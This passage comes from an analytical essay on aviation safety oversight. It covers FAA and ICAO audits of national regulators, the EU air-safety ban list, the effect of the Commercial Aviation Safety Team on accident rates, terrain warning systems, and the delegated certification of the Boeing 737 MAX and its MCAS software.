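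The FAA shared responsibility for these gaps with Colombia's regulator, since it had approved the terms on which Avianca flew to the United States, and they did not require contact with a dispatcher. The NTSB asked Colombia to review its oversight of dispatching and to make Avianca adopt crew resource management. It did not ask the FAA to start inspecting foreign regulators, which the FAA did as its own response, according to its order governing the inspection programme, *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016).

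### How the FAA grades a foreign regulator

The FAA began to work out a method in mid-1991 and tried it in 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. It made the International Aviation Safety Assessment permanent in August 1992 because of what it found on those visits. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the current procedure:

1. A foreign airline applies to the US Department of Transportation for a permit, and the department asks the FAA to evaluate the airline's regulator.
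2. An FAA team, which includes safety inspectors and a lawyer, spends about a week with the regulator. The team works through a published checklist of ICAO standards for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. It does not examine airports, air traffic control or any particular airline.
3. The team writes a report, which the FAA sends to the regulator. If the team found shortcomings, the two sides hold "final discussions", in which the regulator can present its corrections.
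4. The FAA puts the country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards on all eight elements of oversight, from aviation law to the resolution of safety problems. A country that fails on even one goes into Category 2.

Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing services to the United States but may not expand them, and airlines that do not yet fly there may not start. These restrictions apply to well-run and careless airlines alike if they share a regulator. The advantage of judging the regulator is that the regulator watches its airlines all year, whereas an American inspector would see a foreign aircraft only when it landed in the United States.

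The early programme had three grades: acceptable, conditional and unacceptable. The FAA began publishing results in 1994 and merged the lower two in 2000. India first reached Category 1 in 1997. In April 2025 Colombia was in Category 1, while Bangladesh and six eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator were in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

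Mexico lost Category 1 in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. In between, its airlines could not open new routes to the United States, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own flight numbers, according to Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026). The FAA assessed Mexico again in August 2026 and raised 21 findings on a 339-item list, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026). Mexico therefore passed about 94% of the items, but it could still lose Category 1 over a serious failure on a single element. Mexico's regulator expects a follow-up visit in December and the final result in February 2027.

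### ICAO's audits

The American programme covers only countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats through American partners. ICAO began auditing regulators in the 1990s, at first only in states that volunteered. The governments most likely to fail had the least reason to volunteer. Many states had also never told ICAO whether they followed its standards, according to Mondaq's *Aviation safety oversight*. In 1999 ICAO replaced the voluntary audits with compulsory ones for all its members.

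Auditors use a standard set of questions, 790 in the 2022–24 edition, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. ICAO's score, which it calls effective implementation, is the percentage of the questions applicable to a state that have satisfactory answers. Every question counts equally, so a state could score well despite a dangerous gap. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to flight safety.

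The ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives average scores for 159 states, in per cent:

| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
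| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores for the first five elements, which concern setting up a system of oversight, rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores for the last three, which concern using it, rose by only 3.7. Governments have evidently found it easier to pass laws and train inspectors than to make airlines and airports correct what the inspectors find.

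Scores rose in 50 of the 89 repeat audits in the decade to 2024, by an average of 21 points. In the other 39 they stayed the same or fell, with an average fall of 15 points. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its programme works, but the 39 audits without progress show that a state that passes once needs to be checked again.

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. The programme is compulsory, but auditors still need the host government's cooperation, and states postponed ten visits or other activities between 2022 and 2024.

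### What happens when a state fails

ICAO publishes each state's scores on its website. If auditors find that a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that airlines, airports or air traffic services follow ICAO's standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page cautions that such a concern does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO can help the state correct the problem, and keeps a finding open until it sees evidence of the correction. It cannot ground the state's airlines, but other governments can act on what it publishes.

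In December 2012, for example, ICAO's auditors raised two significant safety concerns in India, about flight operations and airworthiness. ICAO accepted India's corrections in August 2013, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The FAA, alerted by the same concerns, visited in September and December 2013 and moved India to Category 2 in January 2014. The main reason was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Indian government records cited in the Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

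The European Union goes further than the United States. Since 2006 it has kept a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or over its territory, so an airline can lose existing flights. In June 2026 the list contained 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. The EU had banned 126 because of weak oversight in 16 countries, and another 22 were certified in Russia. It had banned the other six individually, whereas the American system grades countries and does not ban individual airlines. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft.

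The list also includes airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn people who might board them elsewhere (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*). In a survey for the European Commission (2026), only 12% of Europeans said they checked the list before flying, but only 8% said they would still book with an airline they knew was on it.

Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's list for the list's first twenty years. As part of its effort to end the ban, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven. The EU then removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list in June 2026 (ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026)).

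### Do countries with better audit scores have fewer deaths?

Tyler Spence's master's thesis at Purdue University, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), compared ICAO members' compliance with international standards against their airlines' fatality rates. It found lower fatality rates where compliance was higher, whatever a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. A paper of the same title by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events that vary more than chance alone would explain. It again found that higher compliance went with lower fatality rates, but also that fatality rates were associated with a country's GDP and population.

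Wealth is the main difficulty in interpreting the link between audit scores and crashes. A rich country can afford more inspectors, which raises its audit score, but it can also afford newer aircraft, flight simulators and better runways, which prevent crashes even if nobody audits the regulator. Adjusting for GDP removes only part of the problem, because if two countries are equally rich, the one with the more competent government will probably have both a better aviation regulator and better-maintained airports.

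The accident data are also poor for the airlines where they matter most. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, point out that many airlines with fatal accidents don't publish how much they fly, so nobody can calculate reliable accident rates for them.

Even with perfect data, crashes are too rare to be a useful measure of most individual regulators. IATA's average for 2021–25 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, a country whose airlines made 100,000 flights a year would have one about every 56 years. Even if its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it could easily go five years without one.

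ICAO instead applied the lowest fatal accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years, and found far fewer fatal accidents than that rate would predict. It credits its audits with part of the improvement, along with better technology and other safety measures. The comparison assumes that the rate would otherwise have stopped falling in 1999. But Barnett's figures show that the risk per boarding had already fallen by a factor of almost four between 1968–77 and 1988–97, before the compulsory audits began, so much of the later fall might have happened anyway.

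The audits have not closed the gap between countries either. According to MIT's *Study*, the risk of death roughly halved in 2018–22 in the countries with the worst records, but it fell as fast in the leading countries.

There is better evidence that audits change what regulators do. Before the FAA assessed India again in November 2026, India's regulator inspected airlines in two rounds, concentrating on Air India and IndiGo. Officials said the inspectors had found serious problems and told the airlines to correct them. The regulator may have done some of this only to pass the assessment, but the airlines still had to deal with the problems. A stronger study would follow countries before and after a downgrade, compare them with similar countries that kept their rating, and count inspections and corrected faults as well as crashes.

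### Safety or protectionism?

A government that loses its Category 1 rating has reason to suspect the FAA of a commercial motive, because its airlines cannot expand in the American market while their American competitors can keep adding flights. The FAA decides for itself whether another country meets ICAO's standards. It publishes the category but sends the detailed report only to the foreign regulator and other US officials, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

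The penalty can also look inconsistent, because passengers on existing routes depend on the same regulator that was judged too weak to oversee new ones. The FAA partly met this objection in India's case by watching the existing flights more closely. A freeze also does less economic damage than a European ban and gives the foreign government a reason to improve without cutting off its passengers.

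American airlines also lose when they can no longer sell seats on a partner's flights, so simple protectionism is a less convincing explanation. Restricting market access for safety reasons is not improper in itself, since a government could otherwise ignore a bad audit with little consequence. The objection is persuasive only if trade interests affect the grade.

In the European Commission's survey, 75% of respondents trusted the EU to update its list without political or economic influence, but few of them could know how officials had reached their decisions. A better test for such influence is to compare the FAA's ratings with ICAO's audits, which the United States does not control. The FAA downgraded India after an ICAO warning, which counts against a purely commercial motive, but it did so five months after ICAO had accepted India's corrections. The shortage of inspectors may explain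 the difference, because ICAO had cleared two specific concerns, while the FAA was judging whether India had enough staff to keep overseeing its airlines.

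## The 1997 goal of cutting fatal accidents by 80%, and what lowered the rate

While the FAA was grading foreign regulators, American airlines had a series of fatal accidents. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after wrongly packed oxygen generators caused a fire in its cargo hold. On 17 July TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, counts 13 major fatal accidents and 841 deaths on US airlines from July 1994 to January 1997.

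President Bill Clinton appointed the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, under Vice President Al Gore, in August 1996. In its *Final Report to President Clinton*, issued on 12 February 1997, the commission proposed cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years.

### The target

Before the 1997 goal, more than a thousand people from government, industry and unions agreed at an FAA conference in January 1995 to aim for zero accidents, and they listed 173 high-priority measures. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, counts over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s. The accident rate barely changed. People in government and industry told the auditors that earlier efforts had generally failed when one group did not coordinate with the others whose help it needed.

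Traffic was growing, so a flat accident rate meant more accidents. US commercial aviation averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96. GAO calculated that at the same rate there would be nine in 2007, and that an 80% cut would leave two.

The commission had not specified which kinds of flying the goal covered. Private and other general aviation accounted for 98% of fatal accidents in 1988–97, but its representatives argued that an 80% cut would be impossible without grounding the fleet. They agreed instead to a limit of 350 fatal accidents in 2007, four fewer than in 1999, so the 80% goal applied only to airlines.

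### How CAST chose what to fix

Manufacturers and airlines had formed a safety strategy group in January 1997, a month before the Gore commission reported. Its founders wanted an agenda based on data about recurring causes of accidents, according to TR News. The FAA, NASA, the Defense Department and the pilots' and controllers' unions joined them in what became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Membership was voluntary, and each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to action. The NTSB attended only as an observer.

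CAST began by collecting data on the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of 1987–96 and assigning each accident to one type. By CAST's figures, airliners worldwide had 137 fatal accidents in that decade, with 7,484 deaths. Two types accounted for 73 of the accidents and 62% of the deaths. In one, called controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger, as on TWA Flight 514. In the other, the pilots lose control in flight. CAST addressed these two types first, along with accidents during approach and landing.

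Neither of the crashes that prompted the goal fell into these groups. GAO explains that a fuel tank explosion had caused only one fatal accident in ten years, and the FAA was already working on fuel tanks separately.

For each type of accident, a team of specialists read detailed accident reports and wrote out each sequence of events. They listed every problem, including some the original investigators had not mentioned, and proposed a remedy for each. The team on terrain crashes studied ten accidents and produced 106 proposals. The approach and landing team produced 192.

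A second team decided which proposals to pursue, and CAST's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) describes how it scored them. The first team had rated how effective each proposal would have been in preventing the accidents the team had studied, on a scale up to 6. The second team rated each proposal's feasibility from 1 to 3, averaging scores for technology, money, operations, timing, regulation and public acceptance, and then multiplied the two ratings.

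A warning system that looks ahead for high ground, for example, scored 5 for effectiveness and about 2.17 for feasibility, giving 10.8. The team set the cutoff at 5.1. The table lists some other results with rounded ratings.

| Proposal | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists that give priority to critical items | 5.0 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Forward-looking terrain warning | 5.0 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
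| Automatic altitude callouts on final approach | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Sound alert at the minimum altitude for an approach | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Advanced simulator training before airline service | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Binding order after a critical part first fails | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The proposal in the last row is the step the FAA failed to take after the DC-10 lost its cargo door over Windsor. It got the highest possible mark for feasibility but fell below the cutoff, because faults of that kind had contributed little to the approach and landing accidents under study. Such a score measures a proposal's value against one set of past crashes, so a different set could reverse the ranking.

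The cutoff also involved judgement. Nobody can estimate effectiveness precisely enough to be sure that a proposal scoring 5.1 is better than one scoring 4.8. In a 2014 study, CAST chose its cutoff partly to keep a reasonable balance between design, training and operations, and partly to pass about the same share of proposals as before. The scores still helped separate the strongest proposals from the weakest, which a list of 173 priorities does not do.

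As proposals from different teams began to compete for money, CAST created a permanent group of analysts to compare them. These analysts weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much of the total risk each project would remove. They also accounted for how widely airlines had adopted the change. A device that prevents 90% of a certain type of crash removes about 45% of that risk if only half the fleet carries it.

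CAST estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. The estimated savings exceed the cost by so much partly because CAST had rejected expensive projects that added little safety. The savings figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how many crashes the plan would prevent.

### Flight recorders, staff reports and pooled data

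Past crashes are a poor guide to a danger that has not yet killed anyone. CAST's approach and landing team did not rate the effectiveness of routine flight data monitoring or no-blame reporting. Both are ways to find problems, so their value depends on what they find and whether anyone acts on it. CAST still supported flight data monitoring through its work on crashes into terrain.

An airliner's flight recorder logs speed, height, engine power and many other values. Investigators need this record after a crash, but airlines can also download it after ordinary flights. Software picks out flights that went outside set limits, for instance by descending too fast near the runway. Airlines can also find crews who did not respond to a ground proximity warning, even if the flight landed normally and nobody reported it.

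The recorder seldom shows why a crew did something, so airlines also collect voluntary reports from their staff. Recorder data might show that many crews approach one runway too high and too fast, and pilots might report that controllers keep them high until late in the approach.

One airline may see too few of these events to recognise a pattern, so CAST created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) to combine data from many sources. According to CAST, analysts previously could not search digital flight data and written reports together, and refining a single query could take days.

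CAST's team on runway collisions was the first to work mainly from incidents, because there were few fatal accidents to study. GAO had argued in 2000 that most projects would need measures based on incidents, because fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a particular remedy works. At that time, five teams had begun to carry out remedies, but only the team working on engines that burst and throw out fragments had a way to measure its success.

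### Did the risk fall by 83%?

In 2009 the members of CAST received the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award. NASA's announcement put the fall in the risk of fatal airline accidents at 83% in a decade. Other accounts give different figures:

- Arkansas Online (2007) reported that fatal crashes had fallen by 65% in ten years.
- AeroSafety World gave a 73% fall in risk by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year.
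- A chart by CAST shows an 82% fall between 1996 and 2007, using five-year averages.
- FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives an 83% fall in "fatality risk" from 1998 to 2008.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. The commission's goal was to cut the rate of fatal accidents, regardless of how many people die in each. CAST's chart also shows "full loss equivalents", which weight each accident by the share of people on board who died, so an accident that kills half of them counts as half a loss. The chart's label does not make clear which measure fell by 82%.

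If it was the weighted measure, the figures are fairly consistent. Fatal accidents fell by about two thirds, and the risk of death fell further because the crashes at the start of the period were unusually deadly. On that reading, the airlines cut fatality risk by more than 80% but missed the commission's goal of an 80% cut in fatal accidents. CAST stated its original goal in terms of the fatal accident rate, and its next goal, a cut of at least 50% between 2010 and 2025, in terms of fatality risk.

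Changing the measure made sense. GAO found 12 ground accidents in 1988–97 that each killed one person. Preventing these would have lowered the fatal accident rate faster than preventing terrain crashes by large airliners, but would have saved far fewer lives. But comparing a result measured in fatality risk with a goal set for fatal accidents makes the goal look more fully met than it was.

The choice of starting years also matters. The 841 deaths between July 1994 and January 1997 were nearly half of the 1,756 in US commercial aviation in 1988–97, although those 30 months were only a quarter of the decade. A period chosen because it was bad will usually be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. This applies mainly to deaths, because there were six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, fewer than the decade's average of 8.5.

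The FAA's starting figure for 1998 also looks like an average. No passenger died in a US airline crash that year, so a comparison of 1998 alone with 2008 could not produce an 83% fall. If the FAA used five-year averages, as CAST did, its starting figure includes the crashes of 1994 and 1996. The end date also favored the result, because it excluded the February 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people.

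Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If the old rate had persisted, US airlines could have expected nine fatal accidents in 2007, and the probability of two or fewer would have been about 0.6%, assuming accidents happen independently. But a single good year would not prove that the goal had been met, because an average of four a year, a fall of only 56%, would produce two or fewer about 24% of the time. Five years of data would be stronger evidence, because with a true average of four a year, the probability of ten or fewer accidents in five years is only about 1%.

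Barnett's figures for US airlines also show a large and lasting fall. The risk of death per flight was 95% lower in 2007–15 than in 1994–96. His starting years include the same bad run, but his later period includes the Colgan crash.

How much CAST contributed to the 83% fall depends on what would have happened without it. Worldwide, the risk of death per boarding had been halving about every decade. An 83% fall is about two and a half halvings, so the US rate fell much faster than that trend. But GAO reported that the fatal accident rate of large US airlines had hardly changed for three decades, which would mean there was little existing trend to continue. Neither comparison is exact, because the first uses worldwide deaths and the second uses US accidents.

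CAST's own estimate of a 73% reduction doesn't show what lowered the rate, because it comes from the group's model of what its projects should prevent. The figure looks more like an estimate of what the plan would deliver than a count of crashes avoided. AeroSafety World presents it as a reduction already achieved, but 25 of the 65 projects were still under way in October 2007, and CAST projected in 2008 slides that the reduction would reach 74% by 2020.

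The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, does the same in a summary of lessons from aviation. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, a page in an online aviation encyclopedia, attributes the whole fall to CAST's projects. The evidence does not support that, because the whole US airline industry took part in CAST and there was no similar group of US airlines outside it for comparison.

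### Jets, simulators and better navigation

The largest reduction in the accident rate came long before CAST. GAO reports that large US airlines had 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and one or fewer after jets took over in the 1960s. The 1959 figure is hard to believe for the whole industry, because US airlines made roughly four million departures a year at the time, which would imply about a hundred fatal crashes. It may refer only to the earliest jets, which made few flights that year. The rate fell steeply, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

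Jet engines are far more reliable than the large piston engines they replaced, and they let airliners fly above much of the bad weather. But GAO also credits better instruments, radio beacons and wider radar coverage, which arrived over the same years. The jets had new cockpits as well as new engines, and they flew through airspace where the government was installing radars it had paid for after the Grand Canyon collision.

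Smaller airlines modernised later, so their record offers a partial check. Commuter airlines had about two fatal accidents per million departures in 1982 and 0.3 in 1996. As they replaced small aircraft with advanced turboprops, the larger commuter aircraft became about as safe as big airliners. A similar improvement therefore followed the same kind of change twenty years later, which makes it less likely that the timing of the first was a coincidence. This still doesn't separate the effect of the engines from that of other changes, since the new turboprops also had better equipment.

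General aviation is a useful comparison because most private pilots never flew a jet or trained in an airline simulator. Its fatal accident rate still fell 80%, from six per 100,000 flight hours in 1960 to 1.2 in 1999. Some of the causes must therefore lie outside the airlines, perhaps in navigation aids and weather forecasts that all pilots can use. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the flight hours come from a voluntary survey.

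The effect of simulators is harder to assess because airlines adopted them gradually, while also changing their aircraft and training methods. Simulators let crews practise engine failures and stalls that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air, so it is reasonable to think that they prevent crashes. CAST's experts gave advanced simulator training a moderate 2.8 for effectiveness, but they were judging the effect of adding more of it in 2001, when airlines already used simulators widely. The score does not measure what simulators had done since the 1960s.

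Collision avoidance systems have the opposite problem, because the crashes they prevent are rare. The equipment on one airliner detects the signals of nearby aircraft and, if two are on course to collide, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The United States required it on large airliners by the end of 1993. CAST's figures for 1987–96 include 137 fatal accidents worldwide, of which only two were mid-air collisions, though those two killed 506 people. Neither involved a US airline, so the US count was already zero and could not show an improvement. Better evidence would come from recorded cases in which aircraft were on course to collide and the pilots followed the equipment's instruction to climb or descend.

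### Terrain warnings

The evidence is much stronger for devices that warn pilots about the ground. The first kind, the ground proximity warning system, used a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the surface directly below and sounded an alarm if that height was shrinking dangerously. It could not detect a mountain ahead, so in steep country the alarm might come too late.

The FAA required the system on large airliners in a rule published on 18 December 1974. *The Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (Francis, 2025) describes the requirement as an outcome of the investigation into that crash. But the FAA published the rule only 17 days after the crash, and the NTSB did not finish its report until the following year. The crash may have sped up the rule, but FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System*, the text of a later rule, credits NTSB recommendations and studies that began in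 the early 1970s, before the crash.

In 1978 the FAA extended the requirement to smaller jets with ten or more passenger seats. It left out small turboprops because it thought their pilots could recover from a mistake more quickly. Later studies found that turboprops were flying into the ground too, and that the device could have prevented many of those accidents. In 1992 the FAA ended the exemption for aircraft with ten or more seats. This is close to an experiment, since one group of aircraft got the device and a similar group did not. The comparison would be more convincing with accident rates for both groups, because turboprops also flew into smaller airports with fewer navigation aids.

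On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 struck a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane carried the required warning device, but the warning came too late for the crew to clear the ridge. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine a newer type of system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Because the map covers the terrain ahead, the system can warn the crew much earlier. It also shows high ground on a cockpit display, so pilots may notice the danger before any alarm sounds.

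Two FAA-commissioned studies concluded that the new system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the terrain crashes they examined from 1985 to 1995. These hindsight estimates assume that the equipment would have worked and that crews would have obeyed its warnings, but CAST's own list of research topics included why crews ignore ground proximity warnings.

Airlines began to fit the system before the FAA made it compulsory in March 2000. The rule mattered more for operators who did not want it. The National Business Aviation Association, for example, asked the FAA to exempt company aircraft, citing their safety record. The FAA refused because too many privately operated aircraft had crashed into terrain. It did exempt parachute flights, which stay near their home airfield in good weather, as well as crop spraying and firefighting. Every turbine aeroplane covered by the rule had to have the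 equipment by 29 March 2005.

Potter (2006) stated in *SE001*, an FAA report to CAST, that no US-registered aeroplane carrying the new system had ever flown into terrain. Controlled flight into terrain had been the leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation when CAST first met, but loss of control had since replaced it. In August 2013, however, a UPS cargo jet with the system on board hit the ground just short of a runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots.

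The effect of terrain warnings is easier to isolate because they address only one type of crash. Better engines or better airline management should reduce several types, whereas a terrain warning will not help a pilot who has stalled. When terrain crashes nearly disappear among equipped aircraft but loss of control still causes many deaths, the equipment is the most likely reason for the difference. Some credit also belongs to the better approach procedures and training that CAST was promoting to prevent terrain crashes.

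The effect of the rule is harder to separate from that of the device, because the rule can prevent crashes only if the device works, and the device protects only the aircraft that carry it. Airlines' early purchases suggest that many would have bought it without the rule, but the objections from business aviation suggest that other operators would not have.

### Do airlines learn from accidents and near misses?

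The effect of reporting and investigation can't be measured by tracking one type of crash. A report may contribute to a new chart, a training course or nothing at all. Everyone in American aviation gained access to NASA's confidential reporting system at the same time, in 1976, and comparing national crash rates before and after that year would mix its effect with that of the first terrain warnings, which airlines were installing in the same period. Some researchers have therefore asked more narrowly whether an airline has fewer accidents after experiencing accidents or near misses.

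In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past errors had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Their explanation is that varied causes make managers investigate more deeply, while a series of similar errors makes it easier to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot.

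The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology. Airlines differ in how they respond to an accident and in how useful its lessons are to them.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that compared each airline with itself over time. This controls for lasting differences between airlines, such as the regions they serve. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and after those at other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

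This method could overstate how much airlines learn from their own accidents, because an airline that has more accidents than its average in one period will probably have fewer in the next, even if it has learned nothing. This tendency is less likely to explain an airline's improvement after another airline's crash, although a new rule or device introduced across the industry could.

The most useful finding is the difference between the two kinds of near miss. It fits United's near miss at Dulles in 1974, which the crew recognised only after landing and which led to no recommendation to the FAA. Routine flight data monitoring could help in such cases because software can flag a descent below the safe height even when the crew noticed nothing wrong, but someone at the airline still has to treat the flagged descent as a warning.

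## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

From 2010 to 2018, accidents on US airlines killed one passenger. During those years the FAA certified a new version of the Boeing 737, the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, had done most of the certification work.

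### A new aircraft as a version of an old one

The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Boeing needed a competitor to Airbus's new A320neo, and its executives feared that an entirely new aircraft would cost too much and arrive too late. In January 2012 the company applied instead to amend the 737's type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The certificate dated from 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on it.

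A manufacturer that changes an old design must show that the changed parts, and anything they affect, meet the rules. In July 2012, the FAA decided that the MAX was different enough that it had to meet the latest rules, but Boeing could ask for exceptions where compliance was impractical or would add little to safety. One exception allowed Boeing to leave out a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. New designs had commonly included one since 1982. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

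Amending a certificate is a reasonable way to approve an aircraft whose unchanged parts have been in service for decades. But Boeing listed 201 significant changes, and the process encouraged engineers to consider them one at a time. In 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the process had worked for separate changes but had not adequately covered their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

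Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so any new feature that led the FAA to require simulator training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

### Company staff who act for the FAA

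US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do the same. Under the current US system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees who check designs and aircraft against the rules. At the time of the MAX, the FAA called these employees authorised representatives. Boeing paid the ones in its unit, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

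The main reason for delegating is a shortage of government engineers. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing that favours delegation, puts the number of engineers at about 400 in FAA certification and 40,000 to 45,000 at Boeing. Even if those figures are only roughly right, the FAA could not repeat Boeing's analysis of a new airliner. Another reason is that the people who designed a system tend to know most about how it works.

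The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept 12. These counts don't reflect how important each task was, but they show how much the FAA had come to depend on Boeing's representatives. In a Boeing survey the same month, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

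### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing needed it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall and lose lift. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) says MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

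When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold, MCAS had the flight computer move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor falsely read high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

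In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, because the MAX had to meet FAA requirements on how it behaved near a stall. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

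Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but Boeing employees had been playing down MCAS for years. In June 2013 they had agreed to describe it as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative supported the plan.

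The table shows what Boeing knew and who outside the company did not.

| What Boeing knew | Since | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | November 2012 | FAA, airlines and pilots |
| MCAS had gained more power over the stabiliser | March 2016 | The FAA officials who approved the change to the manual |
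| An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on over 80% of the fleet | August 2017 | FAA, airlines and pilots, until after the Lion Air crash |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test pilot's slower response in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

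Boeing's staff also recognised the fault that later caused the crashes. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about bad sensor data, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues dismissed both concerns, and the representative did not report his to the FAA. Boeing had the expertise that delegation is meant to use, but the FAA did not learn what its representatives had noticed.

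### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor and that the mechanic did not detect the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The repair shop disputed separate FAA findings about its work.

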